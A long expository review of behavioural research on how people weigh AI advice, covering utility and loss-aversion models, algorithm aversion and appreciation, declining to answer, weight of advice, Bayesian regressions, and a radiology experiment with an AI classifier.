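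They tested all this on 202 Mechanical Turk workers who judged 30 patients each. The AI was 87% accurate. Of the participants, 53 worked without AI, and their answers supplied the model's starting knowledge of how people weigh the facts. For everyone else, the researchers used half of each person's decisions to fit the models and the other half to test them. The table gives log loss, with the share of decisions predicted correctly in brackets:

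| Model | Advice shown at once | Advice after a first answer | Explanation only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | 0.435 (80.0%) | 0.413 (82.5%) | 0.563 (71.5%) |
| Logistic regression | 0.522 (75.3%) | 0.446 (80.9%) | 0.549 (72.8%) |
| Utility model from 2022 | 0.573 (73.9%) | – | – |

The new model clearly did better when people saw the AI's advice, but not when they saw only an explanation. The utility model did worse than logistic regression here, although its best versions had matched logistic regression on loans.

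Part of the new model's advantage comes from starting with the answers of 53 other people, while logistic regression had to estimate each person's habits from about 15 decisions. Li and colleagues examined a related advantage by replacing their range of possible weights with a single fixed set. This raised log loss from 0.430 to 0.514 with five decisions per person, but only from 0.394 to 0.416 with 25. Information about how people differ helps most when there is little data on the person in question.

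Participants also took a three-question test of whether they think a problem through or go with their first intuition. Advice shown at once had a larger estimated effect on those who got all three questions right. The researchers suggest that reflective people noticed how good the AI was. Or they may have answered more consistently. Because the AI was usually right, a careful person would often agree with it anyway, and that steady agreement could inflate the model's estimate of the advice's influence.

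### Different kinds of people

All the utility models so far describe a single average person. *Mix and Match* (Lu, Amin Mahmoo and colleagues, 2024) instead assumes several types, each with its own way of judging cases, perceived penalty β and sensitivity δ. Each type averages its own confidence with the AI's, calculates plain expected utilities and follows the logit rule. A person can act like different types in different cases.

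They compared this model with others on the loan data, the diabetes data and a set of income predictions. The results for loans and income, again in log loss, were:

| Model | Loans | Income |
|---|---|---|
| Several types, no probability weighting | 0.491 | 0.656 |
| Utility model with probability weighting | 0.542 | 0.784 |
| Logistic regression | 0.515 | 0.889 |
| Always 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |

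On the income task, the weighted utility model predicted 76% of decisions correctly but had a worse log loss than a constant guess of 50%. This happens when a model assigns too high a probability to predictions that turn out to be wrong. The model with several types had the lowest log loss on both tasks without any probability weighting, so allowing for differences between people seems to matter more than weighting probabilities. However, a standard machine-learning method predicted slightly more loan decisions correctly than the model with several types (64.6% against 63.2%).

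The paper's diabetes results need checking. Its log loss figures for five models match, to three decimal places, those that Li and colleagues reported for advice given after a first answer. Two of the five matches are between different models, which suggests a copying error.

Lu and colleagues found three types of people in the loan data. If utilities have the same form as in the 2022 model, only the combination δ(1 + β) affects choices, and it implies these acceptance rates:

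| Type | β | δ | δ(1 + β) | Accepts at a 40% chance | Accepts at a 60% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0.44 | 3.24 | 4.7 | 28% | 72% |
| II | 0.52 | 4.73 | 7.2 | 19% | 81% |
| III | 0.66 | 7.25 | 12.0 | 8% | 92% |

Type I people accept advice more often when it is probably wrong and less often when it is probably right. The researchers describe them as more trusting because of the first tendency, but "less consistent" would be a better description. The researchers also report that people who perceive higher penalties are more sensitive to utility. If people's choices reveal only the combination of perceived penalty and sensitivity, they can't establish this link, and how the model divides the combination between β and δ would depend on its starting assumptions, including a limit of 1 on the perceived penalty.

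### Simpler models and newer tasks

A much simpler model can be enough for designing an AI adviser. *Designing Behavior-Aware AI* (Mahmood, Lu and Yin, 2024) assumes that people keep their own answer if their confidence in it is above some threshold and otherwise accept the AI's. Under this model, an AI is most useful if it is accurate on the cases where people are unsure. If thresholds are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best training method weights each case by one minus the person's confidence, so a case where people are 60% sure counts four times as much as one where they are 90% sure. In experiments, participants who worked with an AI trained to focus on cases where people are unsure made significantly more accurate decisions than those who worked with a standard AI.

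The threshold model ignores the AI's confidence, and on the three tasks in *Mix and Match* it predicted slightly fewer decisions correctly than the weighted utility model. *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) replaces the utility calculation with a small neural network that predicts a person's decision from the facts of the case and the AI's prediction and explanation. The network can learn patterns that no one wrote into a formula, but its parameters can't be interpreted as beliefs or preferences.

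Newer experiments that measure people's own opinions directly also find that those opinions matter. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people answered a question and rated their confidence before they saw the AI's answer. When the two answers differed, each extra point of confidence on a five-point scale was associated with 42% lower odds of switching to the AI's answer. The analysis covers only 206 decisions by 27 people, but it uses the participants' own opinions rather than opinions from a pilot study.

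*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025) extends the question to planning tasks, where people write an answer and can't simply accept or reject the advice. The researchers measured reliance by how similar the final text was to the AI's advice. Reliance was lower among people who were more confident in themselves and higher among those who were more confident in the AI. The two effects did not interact significantly, roughly as one would expect if people add up the evidence from both sources. Williams and colleagues found a strong interaction in their penguin game, where trust affected reliance only among confident players, so people may not simply add up the evidence in every task.

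*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) separates how people interpret a recommendation from how much weight they give it. Participants who believed the AI was more accurate gave its recommendations more weight, by about 0.03 for every ten percentage points of believed accuracy, but did not interpret them significantly differently. Data on acceptance alone could not have shown this, because someone who reads a recommendation as weak evidence can make the same choice as someone who reads it as strong evidence but gives it little weight.

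## Loss aversion, algorithm aversion and the choice to give no answer

In the loan experiment by Wang and colleagues, loss aversion could not make people prefer advice they thought was probably wrong, because accepting and rejecting it had the same two possible payoffs. It could do so if the advice affected how bad an error felt. In prospect theory, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they have now or what they expected to get. Someone who expected a bonus of $100 and gets $80 may feel that they have lost $20, although they are $80 richer, and loss aversion magnifies that feeling.

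### Being wrong against advice

McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, propose that a machine's recommendation sets the reference point. In their model, a person chooses between a safe action and a risky one, such as refusing a loan or granting it. Refusing a good borrower costs c₁, lending to a defaulter costs c₂, and correct decisions cost nothing. The person also feels an extra cost, Δ₁ or Δ₂, after making an error that the machine had advised against:

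| Machine recommends | Cost felt after refusing a good borrower | Cost felt after lending to a defaulter |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing | c₁ | c₂ + Δ₂ |
| Granting | c₁ + Δ₁ | c₂ |

Institutions create some of these extra penalties. A doctor who departs from accepted practice may face a malpractice suit if the patient is harmed. The penalties can also be larger for one kind of mistake than another. If a judge releases a defendant against advice and the defendant commits a crime, the mistake is visible, but if the judge wrongly jails someone, nobody learns how that person would have behaved.

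Loss aversion leads to the same formula. Suppose the machine recommends refusing. An officer who refuses gets exactly the reference outcome and feels neither gain nor loss. An officer who grants the loan gains c₁ if the borrower repays, because following the advice would have cost that much, and loses c₂ if the borrower defaults. If losses count λ times as much as gains and the chance of default is p, the felt cost of granting is

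λ·p·c₂ − (1 − p)·c₁

The officer grants the loan only if this is below zero, which requires

p < c₁ / (c₁ + λ·c₂)

Someone without loss aversion who faced a cost of λ·c₂ for lending to a defaulter would follow the same rule, so Δ₂ = (λ − 1)c₂. Likewise, Δ₁ = (λ − 1)c₁.

Suppose both errors cost 1 and λ is 2. The officer now refuses whenever the chance of default is above one third. An officer who puts it at 40% thinks the advice to refuse is probably wrong but follows it anyway. Granting the loan has a 40% chance of a loss that feels like 2 and a 60% chance of a gain of 1, for a net felt cost of 0.2, but the real expected cost is 0.4 for granting and 0.6 for refusing.

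Advice of this kind can be worse than none. Suppose half of all applicants default, the officer alone is right 70% of the time, the machine is right 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two disagree, the machine is right 39% of the time (0.18/0.46). That is more than a third, so the officer always ends up with the machine's answer, and the officer's accuracy falls from 70% to 60%. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that in some settings every rule for giving recommendations does worse than giving none. This can't happen to people who correctly treat advice purely as information.

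On the log-odds scale, loss aversion adds a constant, ln λ, in favour of the advice. People who believe the advice too much, by the same constant, would make identical choices. As with probability weighting, asking people for their beliefs would help tell the two apart.

McLaughlin and Spiess also consider people who feel a fixed cost d for overruling the machine, even when they turn out to be right. If both kinds of error cost c, these people follow advice whenever its chance of being right is at least (c − d)/2c. Raising the stakes moves this threshold towards one half, whereas under loss aversion it stays at one third. An experimenter could therefore distinguish this fixed cost from loss aversion by multiplying all the payoffs by the same factor.

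### Withholding recommendations

As a remedy, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that designers make the machine give the recommendation that people follow too readily less often, and give no recommendation when it is unsure. In one of their examples, the officer and the machine each receive a random number between 0 and 1, and the applicant defaults if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The officer sees only their own number and the machine's recommendation. The machine can either divide its numbers into two equal ranges ("grant" and "refuse") or into three, with "don't know" in the middle. If both errors cost the same and loss aversion applies to both recommendations, the officer makes this many errors:

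| Weight on losses | No machine | Two messages | Three messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 1 (no loss aversion) | 25% | 12.5% | 8.3% |
| λ = 2 | 25% | 13.9% | 9.0% |
| λ extremely large | 25% | 25% | 13.9% |

The third message, "don't know", gives the officer more information, and without loss aversion this is its only benefit. Loss aversion makes the message more helpful, because "don't know" leaves the officer free to use their own judgement. If λ is extremely large, the officer overrules the machine only when certain, and a machine that always makes a recommendation is useless.

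A loss-averse officer may treat an exact risk score of 51% as a recommendation to refuse, even though it barely differs from 49%. McLaughlin and Spiess show that a machine that normally displays exact scores can improve decisions by hiding a narrow band of such scores. Hiding them can only harm an officer who has no loss aversion, because it removes information. The paper is purely theoretical, and a real lender's gain would depend on λ, which someone would first have to measure.

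### After people see an algorithm err

The reference point could also be a person's own first opinion. With equal costs and a λ of 2, the same arithmetic then implies that people accept contrary advice only if they think it is more than two-thirds likely to be right. Loss aversion can therefore produce over-reliance or under-reliance, depending on the reference point.

Algorithm aversion, in its strict form, is under-reliance on an algorithm that does better than people. *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) also describes softer forms, in which people prefer human judgement to an algorithm without clear evidence about which is better.

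*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on the strict form. In the first, 361 people predicted how well MBA students had done, using facts such as test scores and work experience, and a statistical model made predictions from the same facts. Some participants first saw how 15 of their own forecasts turned out, some saw how the model's did, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten more students. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

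Participants would have earned $1.78 on average with the model and $1.38 with their own forecasts. Yet those who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than those who had not. The same happened in two online experiments in which 1,446 people ranked US states by their number of airline passengers, although people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both sets of results saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that allow the comparison, even these people were significantly less likely to choose the model than people who had not seen its results.

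Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in algorithms faster than in humans after seeing them make mistakes. Their confidence ratings support this, but participants' estimates of accuracy do not clearly support it. In the larger airline experiment, people who had seen no results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to get 17. Those who had seen both the model's results and their own expected 16 and 9. Both expectations fell by about half but were still too high, since the true figures were about 6 and 2. It was therefore reasonable for people to lose some confidence in the model, but not to reject it, because they still expected it to do much better than they would.

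Most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human, as one would expect if their own forecast were the reference point. However, seeing the model err also made people less likely to choose it over another participant's forecasts, so attachment to one's own opinion can't be the whole explanation.

### Hoping for a perfect forecast

Another explanation is that people care more about being exactly right than about keeping errors small on average. Dietvorst and Bharti (2020), in *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, tested this in nine studies with 4,820 people. They found diminishing sensitivity to error, meaning that each further unit of error bothers people less than the one before. In prospect theory, people respond to losses the same way, and here the reference point is a perfect forecast.

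If a person's displeasure is the square root of the error, an algorithm that is always off by 6 causes a displeasure of 2.45. A human forecaster who is exactly right half the time and off by 16 the other half causes an average displeasure of 2, so the person prefers the human, even though the human's average error, 8, is larger. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?*, an article from the school where both researchers worked, describes this preference as accepting more very bad forecasts for a better chance of very good ones. The preference matters most where outcomes are hard to predict, because even the best algorithm is seldom nearly perfect there.

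Diminishing sensitivity can't fully explain the 2015 results, though. Participants in every condition of the larger airline experiment thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast. The payments also rewarded near misses far more than they punished large errors, and the model's forecasts still earned more.

A performance goal can also act as a reference point. In a study reported by Chicago Booth, people who learned that an algorithm usually fell short of their goal kept to human forecasts, even though they believed the algorithm would do better. Dietvorst interprets this to mean that people use human judgement by default and ask whether an algorithm is good enough, when they should ask whether it is better. Giving people some control may help. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) found in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* that people will use an imperfect algorithm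 if they can modify it even slightly.

### When people prefer algorithms

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found the opposite preference. In three of their experiments, participants made an estimate, received advice and could then revise their answer. Everyone in an experiment got equivalent advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from people. Both descriptions were true, because the advice was an average of many people's estimates. The table shows the weight of advice:

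| Task | Participants | "Algorithm" | "Other people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a person's weight from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Predict songs' chart positions | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| Predict whom a stranger would find attractive | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 academic researchers to predict the results of the attraction experiment. On average, the researchers expected people to give more weight to human advice.

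Two differences in design explain much of the conflict with the 2015 experiments. The first is that Logg and colleagues' participants did not see the algorithm make mistakes. Dietvorst and colleagues' participants who had seen no results also preferred the model or were indifferent. The second is whether the alternative to the algorithm is the participant's own judgement or someone else's. Logg and colleagues repeated the airline task with 403 people who had seen no results. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when it was their own. In Dzindolet and colleagues' study, the 81% of participants who turned down a better detector were also choosing their own answers.

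People can rely on algorithms more than on human advisers and still rely on them too little. In a further experiment, Logg and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from an algorithm that used 314 people's estimates, and others that it came from one random person. Participants would have been most accurate if they had adopted the algorithm's estimate outright (a weight of 1) or averaged their own estimate with the single person's (a weight of 0.5). They actually gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34 and the person's 0.24, so they favoured the algorithm but fell further short of the best weight for it.

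Expertise also affects how much people rely on advice. Logg and colleagues gave forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals, who took little advice from any source. When the advice came from an algorithm, the professionals forecast less accurately than members of the public did.

Qin, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to reconcile the wider literature in *AI Aversion or Appreciation*, a meta-analysis that, according to MIT Sloan, covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants. Coders rated each situation on whether people see AI as more capable than humans at the task and whether the task calls for personal treatment. People tended to prefer AI only when they saw it as more capable and the task did not require a personal approach, as in predicting sales. One of the researchers said in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people are averse to AI if either condition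 fails.

This framework can partly account for the 2015 experiments, because seeing mistakes makes an algorithm seem less capable. But perceived capability doesn't explain the whole effect. In the larger airline experiment, among people who still thought the model was more likely than they were to be exactly right, 55% of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63% of those who had not. The meta-analysis also combines attitudes with behaviour, so some of its results may concern what people say they prefer, which is often a poor guide to what they do.

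### Answering or declining

So far, the user has always had to give an answer. Suppose they can also decline for a payoff of zero. Answering is still worth c − β(1 − c), where c is the chance of being right and β the penalty, so it beats declining only if

c > β / (1 + β)

| Penalty β | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 33% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 10 | 91% |

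Changing β never changed which answer was better when people had to answer, but now that they can decline, it determines whether they should answer at all. In the loan example, the advice had a 73% chance of being right, so the user should accept it if the penalty is 0.5 or 2 and decline to answer if it is 10. The threshold depends only on the size of the penalty relative to the reward, so doubling both doesn't change it.

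With two possible answers, one of them is always at least 50% likely to be right, so declining to answer is better only if β is above 1. With an open question, a person's best guess may have a 10% chance of being right, so declining can be better even when the penalty is small.

Loss aversion can move this threshold in either direction. If β is 1 and λ is 2, people whose reference point is the zero they get for declining count the loss from a wrong answer double, so they answer only if they are more than 67% sure. For people whose reference point is the machine's answer, declining means losing the reward they would have earned if the machine was right. They count that loss double, so they follow advice that has more than a one-third chance of being right.

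### Six questions about films

Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested how AI advice affects whether people decline to answer. In five experiments, they asked 3,132 people six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in a cartoon, and always let them decline. Some participants had access to answers from the language model Step 3.5 Flash. They designed the questions so that the model would nearly always be wrong.

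In the first experiment, people declined to answer 36% of the questions without AI and 6% with it. The model sometimes failed to respond, so the second experiment used recorded wrong answers instead, and the share declined fell from 44% without AI to 3% with it. Nobody had money at stake in either experiment.

In the other three experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer. These payoffs make β equal to 1 and the threshold 50%. Participants in experiments 3 and 4 could choose whether to see the AI's answer, while in experiment 5 it appeared automatically.

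| Experiment | AI | Declined, no stakes | Declined, stakes | Correct, no stakes | Correct, stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | No | 17% | 21% | 28% | 33% |
| 3 | Yes | 1% | 2% | 10% | 17% |
| 4 | No | 32% | 41% | 28% | 27% |
| 4 | Yes | 2% | 8% | 11% | 16% |
| 5 | No | 35% | 39% | 27% | 27% |
| 5 | Yes | 1% | 7% | 7% | 14% |

Without stakes, AI reduced the overall share of correct answers from 27.5% to 9.2%. Besides turning "I don't know" into wrong answers, it must therefore have led some people to give up correct answers that they had or could have worked out. With stakes, the figures for experiment 4 imply that people with AI lost an average of 6 cents per question, while people without it lost half a cent.

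Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that an available answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. But people would also answer more if the threshold stayed the same and the AI made them more confident. In Experiment 3, people with money at stake rated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, and the average was 38 without AI and 74 with it. If these ratings are probabilities, the average with AI was well above the 50% threshold, so answering was usually sensible given what people believed. The ratings therefore favour the second explanation, although they can't rule out a lower threshold as well.

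People without AI were, if anything, too ready to answer. They answered 79% of the questions. If they had answered only when at least 50% confident, their average confidence across all questions would have been at least 39.5%, even if they had no confidence whenever they declined. The actual average was 37.7%, so at least some of them must have answered while below the 50% threshold, unless they used the confidence scale differently.

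Incentives helped only partly. In experiment 4, they reduced the number of times people consulted the AI from 5.3 to 4.5 out of six, and in all three experiments they raised accuracy among people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up answers elsewhere, so web searches may account for some of the gain in accuracy. The incentives were small, at most 60 cents for the whole task.

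Marcoccia and colleagues predicted that stakes would make people decline more questions and that AI would weaken this effect. They found no significant weakening in percentage points. In experiment 4, for example, stakes raised the share of questions people declined by 9 points without AI and by 6 with it. Measured by odds, the effect was larger with AI. Stakes multiplied the odds of declining by about 4 with AI and by about 1.5 without it.

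The scoring may have exaggerated the loss of accuracy. One question asked what vehicle a character drives, and the researchers accepted "a car" as correct. The AI's answer, a Fiat 500, was wrong because the character drives a Toyota. Someone who copied the AI therefore scored worse than someone who just wrote "a car".

The largest limitation is that nearly all the advice was wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues chose questions with wrong advice so that good advice couldn't explain reliance on the AI. But participants had no record of the AI's accuracy. If chatbots had given them correct answers three times out of four in the past, following this one would have been reasonable at a β of 1. If the AI had been right that often here, the same fall in "I don't know" would have made people more accurate. Other models the researchers tried, including ChatGPT-5.5, often answered all but one of the questions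 correctly. The experiments therefore measure the damage when AI is wrong, but they can't show whether people decline to answer too rarely in ordinary use.

A stronger test would mix correct and wrong advice, ask people how likely each answer is to be right, and vary the penalty for a wrong answer. With a penalty of 4, the threshold would be 80%, so people who are 74% confident in an answer from AI should decline to answer. If they answered anyway, inflated confidence could not explain it.

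## How people weigh advice against their own judgement

When people receive a numerical estimate as advice, such as a sales forecast, price or probability, they can move their own estimate part of the way towards it. Psychologists study these revisions with the judge–adviser experiment, in which a participant (the judge) makes a first estimate, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final one. The first estimate shows what the judge would have answered alone, unlike experiments that record only whether people accept advice.

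### The weight of advice

As a formula, the weight of advice is

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a shop manager expects to sell 100 coats, an algorithm predicts 140 and the manager settles on 112. The weight on the algorithm's advice is the manager's change of 12 divided by the initial gap of 40, or 0.3. It would be 0 if the manager ignored the algorithm and 1 if the manager adopted its forecast.

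An average weight can hide what individuals do. A mean of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way to the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it fully and the rest ignoring it. The measure also becomes unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the manager had first estimated 100, the algorithm had predicted 101 and the manager had then rounded up to 105, the weight would be 5.

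If the algorithm had also predicted 100, the weight of advice would be undefined, even though the agreement might have made the manager more certain. Soll, Palley and Rader (2022), in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, therefore distinguish between revising a best guess and revising the probabilities of the possible outcomes. The distinction matters for chatbots because they often agree with their users, as in Maier and colleagues' study of charitable giving, and the weight of advice can't measure the effect of simple agreement.

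### How much weight advice deserves

The ideal weight depends on how accurate the two sources are and on whether they make the same mistakes. Let s_H be the typical error (standard deviation) of the person's first estimate and s_A that of the advice, and assume that neither is too high or too low on average. If ρ is the correlation between the two errors, a person who gives the advice a weight of w ends up with an error variance of

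(1 − w)²·s_H² + w²·s_A² + 2w(1 − w)·ρ·s_H·s_A

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives the weight that minimises this:

w* = (s_H² − ρ·s_H·s_A) / (s_H² + s_A² − 2ρ·s_H·s_A)

Suppose the manager's forecasts are typically off by 20 coats and the algorithm's by 10. If their errors are independent, the ideal weight is 400/500, or 0.8. Correlation changes it:

| Correlation of errors | Ideal weight | Typical error at the ideal weight | Typical error at a weight of 0.3 |
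|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 8.9 | 14.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 9.8 | 15.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 10.0 | 15.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.33 | 8.9 | 16.5 |

As the correlation rises, the ideal weight shifts towards the more accurate source. At 0.5, the manager should adopt the algorithm's forecast. At 0.8, the manager should go past it, from 100 to about 153, because the two sources tend to err in the same direction and the manager errs by more. A manager's forecast that is lower than the algorithm's is therefore a sign that the algorithm's is also too low.

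If both sources are equally accurate, the ideal weight on each is 0.5 however correlated their errors are, but combining them helps less as the correlation rises. Averaging two independent forecasts with typical errors of 20 reduces the error to 14. With a correlation of 0.8, it falls only to 19. A manager who assumed independence in the second case would still weight the forecasts correctly, but would be far too confident in the average because they would expect an error of 14 instead of 19.

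People often give advice too little weight, as Logg and colleagues' participants did. Soll and colleagues note that people's estimates would be more accurate if they gave advice more weight. If the judge's and adviser's errors are independent, a weight of 0.3 on the advice is ideal only when the adviser's typical error is about one and a half times the judge's.

People who most need advice can lose the most by discounting it. Bouacida, Foucart and Jalloul (2025), in *When Expert Advice Fails to Reduce the Productivity Gap*, asked tournament chess players to evaluate positions from past games, then let them revise their answers after seeing those of a stronger or weaker player. Good advice failed to narrow the gap between strong and weak players, partly because weaker players lost more by sticking to their first evaluation.

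People may discount advice for reasons other than distrust of the adviser. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon and colleagues, 2026), participants made guesses based on coloured balls that they and a partner drew from an urn. They gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched the draws. The evidence for this result is not strong (p = 0.04), but it suggests that people may discount a machine's information partly because it isn't their own, rather than because it comes from a machine.

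### A regression for testing Bayes' rule

When the estimate is a probability, economists often use a regression that David Grether introduced in 1980. It takes the log-odds form of Bayes' rule and gives each source of information its own coefficient:

log-odds of final belief = d × log-odds of prior belief + b × log likelihood ratio + error

A person who follows Bayes' rule has a b and a d of 1. People with a b below 1 respond too little to new evidence, and those with a b above 1 respond too much. People with a d below 1 partly neglect what they already knew, such as a base rate, and those with a d above 1 give it too much weight.

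For example, suppose one urn contains two-thirds red balls and another contains one-third. There is a 20% chance that an experimenter has picked the mostly red urn. The experimenter draws three red balls from the chosen urn, replacing each one, so the likelihood ratio in favour of the mostly red urn is 2 × 2 × 2, or 8.

| b | d | Final belief in the mostly red urn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 67% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 41% |
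| 1.5 | 1 | 85% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 59% |

Separating beliefs from choices was difficult in Wang and colleagues' loan models. Grether's regression avoids this problem by using stated beliefs, but people then need a reason to state them honestly.

A badly designed payment can make people report their beliefs less accurately. Suppose a person is 70% sure that a patient is ill, and an experimenter deducts money in proportion to the distance between the reported probability r and the truth (1 if the patient is ill, 0 if not). The expected distance is 0.7(1 − r) + 0.3r, or 0.7 − 0.4r. It is smallest when r is 1, so the person minimises the expected deduction by claiming to be certain. If the deduction depends on the squared distance instead, the expected squared distance is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which is smallest when r is 0.7, the person's actual belief.

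Even with a squared-error penalty, someone who dislikes risk may report a figure closer to 50% to avoid a large deduction. Tanjim Hossain and Ryo Okui's binarized scoring rule solves this by using the squared error to set the chance of winning a fixed prize. Because people win either the whole prize or nothing, anyone who wants it does best by reporting honestly, whatever their attitude to risk.

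### Radiologists with and without AI

The most detailed application of this regression to AI advice is an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked them to assess patients from a chest X-ray, either alone or with AI predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The history included the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, an image classifier called CheXpert, used only the X-ray and gave a probability for each possible condition. For each patient, the radiologists reported their own probabilities and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

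The researchers arranged the readings in three ways:

- 159 radiologists read 60 patients each, 15 per condition, and never saw a patient twice.
- 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, in sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget their earlier answers.
- 35 radiologists read 50 patients without AI and then again with it.

Having the same radiologist read the same case with and without AI shows how their belief about that patient changes with AI, which the regression requires. However, radiologists may remember a case or improve on a second look, and readings without repetition avoid this problem.

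Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy as agreement with the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists. Some radiologists could win $120 under the binarized scoring rule, but this incentive made no significant difference to the results.

The AI model CheXpert was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, and an ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have been more accurate than 86% of them. When the radiologists had access to CheXpert's predictions, their probability estimates moved 18% closer to those predictions, but their accuracy did not improve significantly and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history reduced their average error by 4%, so they had useful information that CheXpert lacked.

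The average effect combines benefits and harms. AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent and did harm when its prediction was in the middle of the range. It also helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that nothing was wrong.

Agarwal and colleagues argue that people who follow Bayes' rule and understand the AI would not do worse with it. They simulated an ideal Bayesian with the same information as the radiologists, and its error fell in the cases where the radiologists' error rose. The harm from uncertain predictions is weaker evidence by itself, because the researchers measured error as the absolute difference between the reported probability and the truth, which rewards overconfidence. Suppose 10% of all patients have a condition, and the AI correctly gives some of them a 40% chance. For these patients, a radiologist who always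 reports 10% has an average error of 0.42, and one who sensibly switches to 40% has an error of 0.48.

### Too little weight, and the same evidence twice

In the best-fitting version of the regression, the radiologists' weight on their own opinion (d) was 0.88 and their weight on the AI's evidence (b) was 0.26. They therefore treated AI evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 as if the ratio were only 1.7. They also underweighted the AI's evidence in two other versions, where b was 0.25 and 0.53.

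Underweighting advice can't explain the harm on its own. People who adjust their judgement in the right direction but not far enough will sometimes fail to correct a mistake, but they will never abandon a decision that the combined evidence supports. People abandon such a decision only when they adjust too far or in the wrong direction.

Radiologists can move in the wrong direction if they forget that the AI analysed the same X-ray. Suppose 10% of patients have a condition, and a radiologist who has read the X-ray thinks this patient has a 50% chance of it. The AI's prediction is 30%. Compared with the base rate of 10%, this looks like evidence for the condition, with a likelihood ratio of 3.9. A radiologist who gave this evidence full weight would go up to 79%, and one who gave it a weight of b = 0.26 would go up to 59%.

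But suppose X-rays that make radiologists 50% sure usually lead the AI to predict about 50% too. A prediction of 30% is then surprisingly low, so the radiologist should become less sure. In the experiment, radiologists on average raised their probabilities when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, whereas an ideal Bayesian would have lowered them.

The regression that ignores this overlap fitted much better than two that allow for it, with a misfit statistic of 3 compared with 32 and 29. The researchers also sorted the readings by how an update that ignores overlap compares with the correct one. The table shows how access to AI changed the average error, so negative numbers are improvements:

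| Update that ignores overlap | Share of readings | Radiologists | Ideal Bayesian | Best-fitting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too large | 25% | −0.095 | −0.208 | −0.018 |
| Right direction, too large | 52% | +0.032 | −0.010 | +0.001 |
| Wrong direction | 23% | +0.042 | −0.085 | +0.023 |

The model correctly predicts the direction of all three effects, which is good evidence that radiologists neglect overlap. But it predicts the size of the effects poorly. In the top row, it predicts less than a fifth of the actual improvement, so radiologists used the AI's predictions better in those cases than the model implies.

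Overlap should shift weight towards the more accurate source, as it did for the coat forecasts. For most of these radiologists that source was the AI, so the low weight they gave it is hard to defend as a rough allowance for overlap, as one might defend the loan decisions.

Distrust doesn't seem to be the main cause either. In a survey, only 16% of participants said they thought the AI was inaccurate. In a study of fact-checking with AI, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that people gave the AI too little weight, more because they overestimated their own information than because they underestimated the AI. If the same is true of radiologists, telling them how good the AI is may help less than showing them how often they themselves are wrong.

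The estimates have some weaknesses. Nobody can observe what a radiologist noticed in an X-ray, so Agarwal and colleagues inferred it from the probabilities that the radiologist reported without AI. If those reports leave out something that the AI also detected, the researchers will have misjudged the overlap between the two. They did not preregister this part of the analysis. The figures also describe an average radiologist, but 48% of the participants improved with AI.

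### Who should read which X-ray

If people use AI badly, a hospital may do better to divide cases between radiologists and the AI than to show radiologists the AI's prediction for every case. Agarwal and colleagues calculated when to use the AI alone, a radiologist alone or a radiologist with AI to assess patients for one condition, airspace opacity, given the AI's prediction for each patient. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient and varied the cost of missing a real case.

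If a missed case costs less than $100, the AI should decide almost every case. If it costs a great deal, radiologists should handle 51% of cases, most of them without seeing the AI's prediction. When the AI's prediction strongly indicated that a condition was absent, seeing it helped radiologists, but the AI alone did better. When the prediction was uncertain, radiologists did better without it. Compared with sending every case to an unassisted radiologist, the most accurate division of cases would reduce costly errors and save about $4.90 per patient.

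The best policy in the fact-checking study also automates the cases in which the AI is confident, but it shows people the AI's prediction in the rest. Showing the prediction added a negligible benefit. The two studies differ on whether to show uncertain predictions, but in both, most of the gain comes from dividing the work between people and the AI.

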